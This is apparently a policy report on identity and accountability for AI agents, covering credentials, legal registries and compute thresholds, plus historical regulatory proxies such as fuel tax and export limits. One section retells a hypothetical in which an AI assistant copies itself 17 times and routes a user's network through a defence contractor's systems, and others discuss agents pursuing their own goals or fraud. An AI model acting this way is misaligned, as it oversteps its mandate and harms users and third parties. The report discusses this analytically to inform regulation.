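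2. Binding. The issuer verifies the bakery's identity, much as a bank would, and certifies that the agent with this key acts for the bakery.

3. Scope. The bakery sets limits. The agent may buy flour and sugar from two suppliers, for up to $500 per order.

4. Expiry. The credential stops working after a week unless the bakery renews it, so a forgotten agent cannot keep ordering for years.

5. Revocation. If something goes wrong, the bakery cancels the credential, and the issuer publishes the cancellation for suppliers to check.

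A supplier that receives a signed order knows that an agent sent it, which business the agent works for, and whether the order is within the agent's limits. If the agent logs in with a shared password instead, the supplier sees only the account name, and the agent can do anything the account allows.

Revocation is the hardest stage because agents act quickly. If a supplier updates its list of cancelled credentials once an hour and a faulty agent orders every ten seconds, the supplier could accept 360 orders, each within the $500 limit and together worth up to $180,000, before it learns of the cancellation. The bakery also needs a limit on total spending, and suppliers need to check for cancellations more often when agents can spend more.

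Much of the technology already exists. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed a system of "authenticated delegation" that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Their system uses one digital token to identify the user, another to describe the agent, and a third to record what the user has allowed the agent to do. A business can check all three before it accepts a request.

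In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, also published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing standards to identify agents, control what they can reach and record what they do. The proposed project focuses on agents inside organisations, which is the easier case because one employer can control both the agents and the systems they use. Dots visit thousands of businesses that have no such relationship with OpenAI or with one another.

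### When a valid credential isn't legal authority

A credential can be valid even though the person who set it up had no right to do so. Suppose an apprentice at the bakery is allowed to spend $50 but sets the agent's limit at $500. A $400 order from the agent would have a valid signature and be within the limit, but the bakery never gave anyone permission for it. A court might still hold the bakery to the deal under agency law if the supplier reasonably relied on the credential.

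Blycha, Myint and colleagues call this kind of problem the "legal attribution gap" in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They observe that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

They propose an independent registry in which every AI system is a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Each entry comes with a machine-readable legal document, which software checks whenever the agent acts. The document can reflect the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. For the bakery, the registry could record that only the owner may authorise orders above $50, and the software would stop the $400 order before it reached the supplier.

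This works well for definite rules, such as a spending limit. Many legal rules are much vaguer, and software would often get it wrong if it had to decide whether an agent's price was "unfair" or its warning "adequate". Blycha and colleagues want organisations to deal only with registered agents, but they list participants outside the system as one of its limitations.

Those outsiders are the registry's biggest weakness, because people who plan to break the law have the most reason not to register. Number plates have the same weakness, but a police officer can see that a car has no plate and stop it. An unregistered agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user. A registry would therefore depend on banks, shops and cloud companies to demand registration and find a way to detect agents that pretend to be people.

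### Counting agents that can copy themselves

Registries also have to decide what counts as one agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and each remaining system followed instructions, according to its records.

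Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might require in such a case. "Thin" identity, which they compare to know-your-customer (KYC) checks, connects each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another, so that the law can assign duties, permissions and penalties to the right one. CME's operator identifiers are close to thin identity. The European algorithm designations go partway towards thick identity because they single out a program, but only the firm that runs it can be punished.

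They argue that thin identity won't be enough, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. An agent with goals of its own might respond to a penalty that made those goals harder to achieve, as a company responds to the threat of damages. But the penalty has to reach the agent that misbehaved. Fining one of 18 identical assistants might have no effect on the other 17, and deleting it achieves little if an exact copy is still running.

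The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. The agent in charge could give other agents limited permissions under that certificate, for example to rent computers but not to borrow money.

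The ownership requirement provides thin identity, while thick identity is supposed to develop through competition. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managing agents would therefore have a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would act consistently enough for the law to treat each as a single agent.

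The argument for thin identity is much stronger than the argument for thick identity. Human ownership gives investigators somewhere to start, although people could be paid to pose as the owners of A-corps, just as people are paid to front companies under Britain's requirement for a human director. The argument for thick identity assumes that badly organised A-corps will fail before they do much damage. But ordinary companies can survive for decades while breaking the law, and agents planning a single large fraud might not need their A-corp to survive it.

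If the bakery's agent makes 17 copies of itself and each inherits the $500 limit, the original and its copies can together spend $9,000. If they all use the same key, the supplier can't tell which one sent a bad order. A better design would give each copy its own key and a share of the original $500. An investigator could then trace an order to one copy, and the bakery could cancel that copy without stopping the rest. This works without deciding whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18.

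### The cost to privacy

An agent that shops, books medical appointments and donates to political campaigns could leave the same identifier with every organisation it contacts. Anyone who combined those organisations' records would learn more about the user than any single organisation knew. Even if the identifier contained no name, one delivery address would be enough to identify the user.

A compromise could work like number plates, which anyone can read but only officials and a few others can use to look up the owner. An agent could show each business a different identifier, and the issuer could reveal the principal only under a court order. Businesses would find it harder to combine their records, but the issuer could still see everything. If the issuer also ran the agent, it would add users' verified identities to what it already knew about their lives.

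Identity checks also create records that criminals want to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in connection with age checks. Such documents show details like dates of birth, which users can't change after a breach as they would a password.

Personhood credentials avoid most of these problems because they never reveal a name, but for the same reason they don't help a victim find out who caused a loss. The right choice depends on what the agent is doing. A discussion forum mainly needs to stop one person from posing as thousands, so a personhood credential is enough. A bank that lets an agent transfer $20,000 needs to know whose agent it is. Requiring full identification on the forum too would sacrifice a lot of privacy for very little extra safety.

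### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Identity checks could also apply to whoever rents the computers that AI runs on. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers who rent enough computing power to build advanced AI. The cloud company would be a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, since it could refuse to rent out its machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

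KYC suits large training runs because they are expensive and hard to hide. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost almost $140 million at $2 an hour. A $10,000 background check would add less than 0.01 per cent to the bill. The chips also have to exchange data constantly, so the customer usually has to rent thousands of them together, and the cloud company's sales staff will know who the customer is.

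Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the same cloud companies also run finished models, so they could in principle check those customers too. But they would face huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software, rather than a few customers with long training jobs, and a $2 identity check is a serious cost for an account that spends $5 a month.

A customer can also spread small requests across many accounts, because each request is independent of the others. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to copy the models' abilities. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer.

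Even accurate account details may not identify the person using the model. A company that builds a tutoring app might have one account with an AI provider and 100,000 students. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would identify the company, but the provider could learn who the students are only if the company checked them too. To find misuse among them, the provider might have to read their requests, which Ansari considers a greater threat to privacy than monitoring training runs. People who download a model and run it on their own computers are not customers of any provider.

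AI companies have responded by checking some customers more thoroughly than others. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through its API. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes mass fraud harder, much as a personhood credential would, because verifying 24,000 organisations within 90 days would require 24,000 people's documents. The requirement doesn't affect most small customers, but anyone able to borrow or buy enough identities can still get around it.

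## Which measured proxies survived earlier changes in technology?

Identity checks fail when the wrong person, or nobody, is behind an account. A rule that measures a quantity avoids this problem, since a litre of petrol carries the same tax whether a human or a computer drives the car. But the quantity has to keep tracking what the rule is meant to control, and new technology can break that link. This happened, in different ways, to a tax on fuel, a tax on engines, a limit on computer exports and a limit on sales of cold medicine. International controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have held up much better.

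### Fuel tax

In 1919 Oregon became the first American state to tax petrol, and the federal government followed in 1932. Fuel was a good proxy for road use because similar cars burned similar amounts per mile, and heavy lorries, which do more damage to roads, burned more. It was also easy to measure, because the government collects the tax from fuel suppliers and doesn't need to know how far anyone drove.

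The federal gasoline tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year pays $88 in a car that gets 25 miles per gallon, $44 in one that gets 50, and nothing in an electric car, for much the same use of the road.

Fuel taxes provided 82 per cent of the federal Highway Trust Fund's revenue between 2015 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). LAist reports that the fund now falls short every year, by an estimated $17 billion in 2026, and that Congress makes up the difference from general taxation.

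Electric cars have caused very little of this shortfall so far. Streetsblog USA (2026) describes a Consumer Reports analysis that found the tax had lost 81 per cent of its purchasing power since 1993. The rising cost of building highways explained 77 per cent of the loss, more efficient cars 15 per cent and electric cars 2 per cent. So Congress's failure to raise the rate caused more than four times as much of the loss as the weakening link between fuel and driving. Tying the rate to general inflation would have prevented only part of the loss, because construction costs rose almost twice as fast.

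Other policies also affect how quickly the link weakens. In early 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected revenue to peak at $44.2 billion in 2026 and fall below $38 billion by 2035, according to the campaign group Transportation for America (2026). The Trump administration then ended the $7,500 tax credit for electric cars and relaxed emissions targets. The CBO now expects petrol tax revenue to grow slightly over the next ten years, according to the road builders' association ARTBA (*Highway Trust Fund Revenues Grow Beyond Previous Projections*).

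Some governments have started to charge for distance driven. New Zealand has done this for diesel vehicles since the 1970s, partly because farmers and fishermen burn a lot of diesel without using the roads. Electric cars joined the scheme in 2024. The government now wants to move all 3.5 million light vehicles to electronic road charges, which would replace a petrol tax of about 70 New Zealand cents a litre (New Zealand National Party's *Next steps on replacing petrol tax with electronic road user charges* (2025)). The transport minister, Chris Bishop, said petrol tax had long been a proxy for road use, but that the link was weakening as cars became more efficient (Local Matters' *Petrol Tax replaced by digital road user charges*). The transport agency has set no date for the full change (NZTA's *Replacing fuel tax with road user charges*).

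Oregon's *House Bill 3991* will require existing electric cars to pay by the mile from July 2027, and new electric cars and hybrids from 2028. Voters have since rejected most of the law's other tax and fee rises. The state's existing voluntary scheme charges two cents a mile (Oregon Department of Transportation (2026)). Drivers will be able to choose an annual fee instead, which again weakens the link with road use. When the bill was still a proposal, Fortune (2025) reported that the choice was between 2.3 cents a mile and $340 a year. Under those terms, anyone who drove more than about 14,800 miles a year would have saved money with the flat fee and paid nothing for extra miles.

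Britain plans to charge electric cars 3 pence a mile and plug-in hybrids 1.5 pence from April 2028. The UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) says the rates will rise with consumer prices. This should help Britain avoid the American mistake of leaving a rate unchanged for decades. The charge should raise about £1.2 billion, although it is half what a petrol driver pays in fuel duty and exempts electric vans (Transport + Energy, 2026).

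Distance measures road use more directly than fuel does, but it is harder to observe. British drivers will estimate their own mileage, and officials will compare the estimates with readings from the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test. Cars under three years old don't need the test and will have no annual mileage check, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Government confirms eVED tax after consultation*. Someone who declares 5,000 miles a year in a new electric car and drives 10,000 could underpay by £150 a year until the first test. A flat charge per mile also ignores vehicle weight, which fuel tax roughly reflected and New Zealand's road charges take into account.

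### The horsepower tax

From 1910 British car owners paid an annual tax that rose with the horsepower of the engine. Testing every engine would have been expensive, so the government used a formula that the Royal Automobile Club (RAC) had devised in 1906 to help buyers compare cars:

horsepower = *D*² × *N* / 2.5

*D* is the bore, the diameter of each cylinder in inches, and *N* is the number of cylinders. The formula leaves out the stroke, the distance that each piston travels up and down. It assumes that every engine's pistons move at 1,000 feet a minute, under the same average pressure and with the same losses. At a fixed piston speed, a longer stroke means fewer strokes a minute and adds no power, so power depends only on the pistons' total area.

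These assumptions were reasonable in 1906. The average British car of 1907 had a stroke only 1.12 times its bore, according to Anders Clausager's history of the tax in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015). But pistons soon moved faster and pressures rose. Engineers also saw that making the cylinders narrower and longer would reduce the tax without changing the size of the engine.

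Two four-cylinder engines of about 1.5 litres could be taxed differently. An engine with a bore of 69 millimetres and a stroke of 100, typical British proportions in the 1930s, had a rating of 11.8 horsepower under the formula, which the tax office rounded up to 12. The 1938 German Opel Olympia's engine, with a bore of 80 millimetres and a stroke of 74, had a rating of 15.9, rounded up to 16. At the rate then in force, 15 shillings per horsepower, the owner of the first car paid £9 a year and the owner of the Opel paid £12, a third more for an engine of the same size.

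The average ratio of stroke to bore in British engines rose accordingly, from 1.12 in 1907 to 1.37 in 1911 and 1.52 in 1924. In 1938–39 the average for 13 small British engines was 1.56, compared with 1.19 for 16 small engines from the rest of Europe. The comparison is useful because designers in the rest of Europe had access to the same fuels and metals, but it is imperfect because German designers also wanted engines that could run fast for hours on the new motorways.

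Historians disagree about whether the tax also made British cars smaller. Roy Church thought it did not create the British light car, which already existed when the government raised the tax to £1 per horsepower in the early 1920s. Clausager replies that an earlier version of the tax had been influencing designs since 1909. He also notes that the 12-horsepower Morris Cowley replaced the 23-horsepower Ford Model T as Britain's most popular car, even though the Morris cost more to buy. The annual tax was £23 on the Ford and £12 on the Morris, so Clausager's case is fairly strong, though a slump in 1920–21 also made people want cheaper motoring.

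By the 1930s the horsepower rating was a poor measure of an engine's power. Ford sold a V8 in Britain that the formula rated at 22 horsepower but that produced about 60. The tax still raised money reliably and, together with import duties, protected British manufacturers from large American cars, which may be one reason it lasted so long. A government may therefore keep a proxy that no longer measures its target if it still brings in revenue.

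The tax did hurt exports, because buyers in Australia or South Africa wanted larger engines. In 1947 the government replaced it, for new cars, with a charge of £1 for every 100 cubic centimetres of engine capacity, and a year later with a flat £10 per car. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* found that a few tiny pre-war cars were still paying by the old formula in 1965. Its writer had once considered narrowing the cylinders of his Austin Seven to qualify. France, by contrast, introduced a very heavy annual tax after 1945 on cars with engines above roughly three litres, which Clausager partly blames for the end of luxury makers such as Bugatti and Delage.

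British engines changed shape again once the formula had gone. *A Review of Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, which describes the old formula as a "millstone" for designers, found that engines were moving towards equal bore and stroke. The 1959 Ford Anglia had a one-litre engine with a bore of 81 millimetres and a stroke of only 48. The RAC formula would have taxed it at 17 horsepower, more than double the rating of a typical pre-war British car with an engine that size.

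### Supercomputer export limits

Powerful computers can help a government to design weapons and break codes, so the United States requires a licence to export them to certain countries. During the 1990s its proxy for military usefulness was a computer's theoretical speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This made sense when there were few supercomputers, nearly all of them single machines from American companies. (The thresholds for training AI models, by contrast, count the total operations in a training run instead of operations per second.)

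*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the threshold changed. From 1996, limits differed by country group, and the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the group that included China, Russia and India.

| Year announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
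| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. It had to rise because ordinary computers were catching up. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that counted as high performance in 1992.

Raising the limit did not solve the problem of clusters, groups of ordinary computers that work together on one task. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that researchers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One laboratory in India, a country subject to the limit, already had a cluster. GAO called the control system "ineffective" because a buyer could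 get around it by ordering many small computers instead of one big one.

GAO also found that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended mainly on processor speed and left out how quickly data moved between the processor, memory and other processors. A group of officials, industry representatives and academics concluded in 1997 that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

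Experts disagreed about how well clusters could substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to operate, because its users had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. The State Department thought clusters had made control impossible, while a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they could not match a single high-performance machine (GAO's *Export Controls* (2002)). Both may have been right about different jobs, since clusters suit problems that divide into independent parts and do worse when the parts constantly need each other's results.

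More basically, the government rarely established which speeds were dangerous. When President Clinton raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, the administration's report to Congress discussed 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier study had identified for computers up to that speed. The government justified the 190,000 MTOPS limit by saying that ten companies would soon be selling machines that fast. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. The government was by then basing the threshold on what companies expected to sell, whether or not those machines were safe to export. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention that engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, well below the 1994 limit.

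Three outside reviews in 2000 and 2001 recommended abandoning MTOPS, and Clinton said he supported ending the controls altogether. But a defence act for 1998 had written the controls into law, so he left them in place. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing them.

The change finally came in April 2006, after about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls had agreed on a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the formula, which counts only the high-precision arithmetic that scientific work needs. It multiplies a computer's speed by 0.9 for vector computers, a specialised design with particular military value, and by 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second), so a vector computer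 needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one above 2.5.

This was an improvement, because the weights reflected the difference between a vector machine and a collection of ordinary processors. But the new threshold has also had to rise with the market. In 2023, officials raised it from 29 to 70 to allow for "a few years' growth before another adjustment" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023)). They expected no change in the number of licence applications, since the increase only kept pace with the technology. In October 2022, the United States had added separate controls on the advanced chips that go into supercomputers, which also apply to someone who buys the chips to build a cluster.

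### Plutonium and enriched uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that governments are not secretly diverting material to weapons. It uses a measure called a significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear bomb after manufacturing losses. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope.

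The amount of nuclear material is a good proxy because a nuclear bomb cannot work without it. The explosion comes from a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Only a few isotopes can sustain a fast enough reaction and be obtained in bulk. Uranium-235 is the only one found in nature in useful amounts, and makes up just 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, so a country has to enrich it in a specialised plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then chemically separated. There are few other candidates, and the IAEA has monitored two of them, neptunium and americium, since 1999.

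Even the hydrogen bomb, the biggest advance in weapons design, requires plutonium or enriched uranium, because although it gets much of its energy from fusion, it needs a fission bomb to set it off. Better designs can reduce the amount of material but not eliminate it. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms, already less than a significant quantity. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers could use far less, and that the IAEA should reduce its figure for plutonium to about 1 kilogram. The agency did not change it. Their criticism affects where to set the threshold, but weighing plutonium would remain the right approach at either figure.

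A large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel might process 8,000 kilograms a year. If inspectors can measure that flow to within 1 per cent, their uncertainty is still 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so they also rely on cameras, seals and visits.

Inspectors can also measure only what they can reach. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to buildings they had been inspecting. The IAEA left its significant quantities unchanged and sought more access. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, a country gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including some where it has declared no nuclear material.

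Iran shows both the value of the measure and its limits. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and governments everywhere understood what that meant. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the inspectors lost track of the material, so nobody outside Iran could measure the proxy, although it was still as closely tied to the danger as before.

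The IAEA has little power to punish anyone. It can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, whose members may disagree about what to do. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The proxy has survived, but it hasn't always prevented the harm. The small number of nuclear-armed countries, nine, doesn't prove that inspections work either, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme have also discouraged countries from building a bomb.

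### Drug precursors

A precursor is a chemical that drug makers turn into a drug. Limiting its sale is somewhat like controlling plutonium, because both restrict an ingredient, but chemists often know several ways to make the same drug.

American controls on methamphetamine ingredients have led producers to switch from one ingredient to another and eventually back to the first. In 1980 the government tightly restricted P2P, then the usual starting chemical, and producers switched to ephedrine. When Congress regulated bulk ephedrine in 1988, they turned to over-the-counter medicines containing ephedrine or the closely related decongestant pseudoephedrine.

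In 1995 federal agents shut down two large suppliers of these chemicals. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009). The price of methamphetamine tripled, purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions fell by half. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months. The control clearly restricted something producers needed, but they replaced it in little more than a year.

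Since 2006, Congress has also required American shops to keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and record the sale. Nobody may buy more than 3.6 grams in a day or 9 grams from shops in 30 days. The 30-day limit is enough for a bad cold but would make at most about 8 grams of methamphetamine. Someone who wanted to make a kilogram a month would need more than 120 people buying up to the limit.

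Some producers organised groups of buyers who went from shop to shop, each staying under the limit, a practice police call "smurfing". It resembles the use of 24,000 accounts to copy Anthropic's models, since in both cases no single customer looked unusual. Police found roughly 24,000 American methamphetamine labs and dump sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but the number rose again to about 15,000 by 2010.

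Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine from the mid-2000s and banned most uses of it in 2008, and larger producers there went back to making methamphetamine from P2P. By 2012, more than nine in ten of the methamphetamine samples that the US Drug Enforcement Administration analysed were made from P2P. Deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from under 3,000 in 2012 to more than 30,000 in 2021, although many of those who died had also taken fentanyl.

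Regulators responded by controlling the chemicals used to make P2P. The United Nations added one of these to its international list in 2014 and others in 2019 and 2020. Each addition causes trouble for producers for a while, but they only have to find a chemical that isn't listed yet. Officials then have to identify that chemical and agree to list it before they can restrict it.

The limits on cold medicine helped make small home labs, which cause fires and poison the children who live in them, much rarer in the United States than they were in 2004. But the limits also hurt honest buyers. Many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which shops could sell without restrictions, and in 2023 a panel of advisers to the Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine doesn't work as a decongestant when taken by mouth.

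### What the lasting proxy had in common with the others, and what it didn't

The table applies the five tests from the beginning of the report to each proxy.

| Proxy | Does the harm or activity require it? | Cheap to observe? | Hard to substitute? | Someone to sanction? | Easy to update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, for road use | Not since electric cars | Yes, at the supplier | For most of a century | Fuel suppliers | No, US rate fixed since 1993 |
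| Bore and cylinders, for engine power | Only loosely | Yes | No, engineers lengthened the stroke | Car owners | No, it took until 1947 |
| MTOPS, for military computing | Partly | Yes for one machine, no for a cluster | No, for many tasks | Exporters | Number yes, formula no |
| Fissile material, for nuclear bombs | Yes | With access, yes | Yes | Governments, but weakly | Seldom necessary |
| Pseudoephedrine, for methamphetamine | No | Yes, at the shop | No | Shops and buyers | One chemical at a time |

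Proxies failed even when they were easy to observe and there was someone to punish. Anybody could measure a cylinder or count cold tablets, while inspectors struggle to account for every kilogram of plutonium in a large plant. A British driver who avoided the horsepower tax was also much easier to punish than a government that builds a bomb.

Whether people could substitute something else explains the results much better. Four of the proxies depended on methods that people happened to use at the time: petrol engines, nearly square cylinders, single large computers or one chemical recipe. A better or cheaper method could replace each of these. Nuclear weapons depend on the properties of a few isotopes, which engineers can use more efficiently but cannot replace. The fuel tax lasted so long because cars had no practical alternative to petrol or diesel for most of the twentieth century.

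Substitution can ruin a rule even when people aren't trying to evade it. British engineers lengthened engine strokes partly to save tax, and methamphetamine producers changed ingredients because of the controls. But most people who buy an electric car are not trying to avoid fuel tax, and scientists built clusters because they were cheap. Stricter enforcement could have done little about either, since it is legal to buy an electric car or link a few hundred office computers.

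Frequent updating is of limited help. American officials changed the MTOPS limit seven times in ten years, but it still followed the computer market. Updating works best when officials know what level of the proxy is dangerous or, for a tax, how much money they need. Congress could have restored most of the fuel tax's lost value by raising the rate, but changing the MTOPS limit would not have corrected how the metric counted clusters.

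The more promising changes made the measure track what the rule was meant to regulate more closely. New Zealand did this by charging for distance, and the United States by weighting vector computers more heavily. But such changes usually made measurement harder. For example, a tax official can check a fuel supplier's accounts much more easily than the mileage of millions of cars.

These five cases can suggest this pattern but cannot prove it, because they were chosen partly for being well known and only one is a clear survivor. Nuclear material also differs from the others in ways unrelated to substitution. Few places produce it, and governments care far more about it than about cold tablets. The blood-alcohol limit for drivers gives some further support, since it has lasted for decades and nobody can get drunk without alcohol. But a driver impaired by cannabis can pass a breathalyser, so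 even that proxy covers only one cause of impaired driving. A better test would take measured proxies from old statute books, chosen without knowing what became of them, and check whether the ones with no substitute lasted longer.

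## How do compute thresholds work, and which models do they catch?

Several laws on advanced AI use training compute, a newer measured proxy, to identify the models that might do the most harm. These laws count total operations, not speed, so a slow cluster that runs for a year can cross the same threshold as a fast one that runs for a month.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. About 1,000 A100s running at that speed would take a year to reach 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold.

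### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

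Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but 38 per cent of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed California's threshold.

A second method multiplies the number of chip-hours by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed achieved in practice. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and said they ran at 38 to 43 per cent of that speed. That gives between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The result is 10 to 25 per cent higher than the formula's, perhaps because the hours include interrupted or repeated work. Both methods put Llama between the two thresholds.

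Training compute is easier to miscalculate for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the parameters in use, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The lower figure is right because the computer performs no operations with the parameters a token doesn't use.

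### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using compute, mainly that it tracks capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws": a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its training compute rises. Models that predict text better also tend to be more capable in other ways. More capable models can do more damage if somebody misuses them, and more people come to rely on them.

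The other reasons are practical. Developers can calculate compute easily. They can estimate it before training starts and know it before release, while a test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing how the model works. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold spares small firms. At the prices used earlier for rented chips, even reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million.

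Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will generally get a less capable model. They acknowledge that better methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction is fair, but a threshold can fail even if nobody is trying to evade it. The export controls failed although few of the scientists who built clusters were trying to get around them.

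They propose using compute only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, a more modest role than some of the laws' critics assume. They call compute "an even cruder proxy" for risk than for capability. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Regulators could require some precautions from the start, but a developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

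This kind of filter still misses dangerous models that need little compute. The US executive order of October 2023 tried to cover one group of them with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler would leave most such models to other laws.

### What each law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, became the template for other states. New York passed a law in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's more closely. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). All three states use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in annual revenue for the developer (Davis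 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | European Commission |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Publish a report on each model and report incidents. Large developers also publish a safety framework | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
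| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Closely follows California | Similar to California, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Legislature. A new state office can also make rules under the law |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to New York. Large developers also need yearly independent audits from 2028 | Legislature, on advice from the emergency management agency |
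| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Operations used in training | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk", but its developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its July 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have lighter duties, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy.

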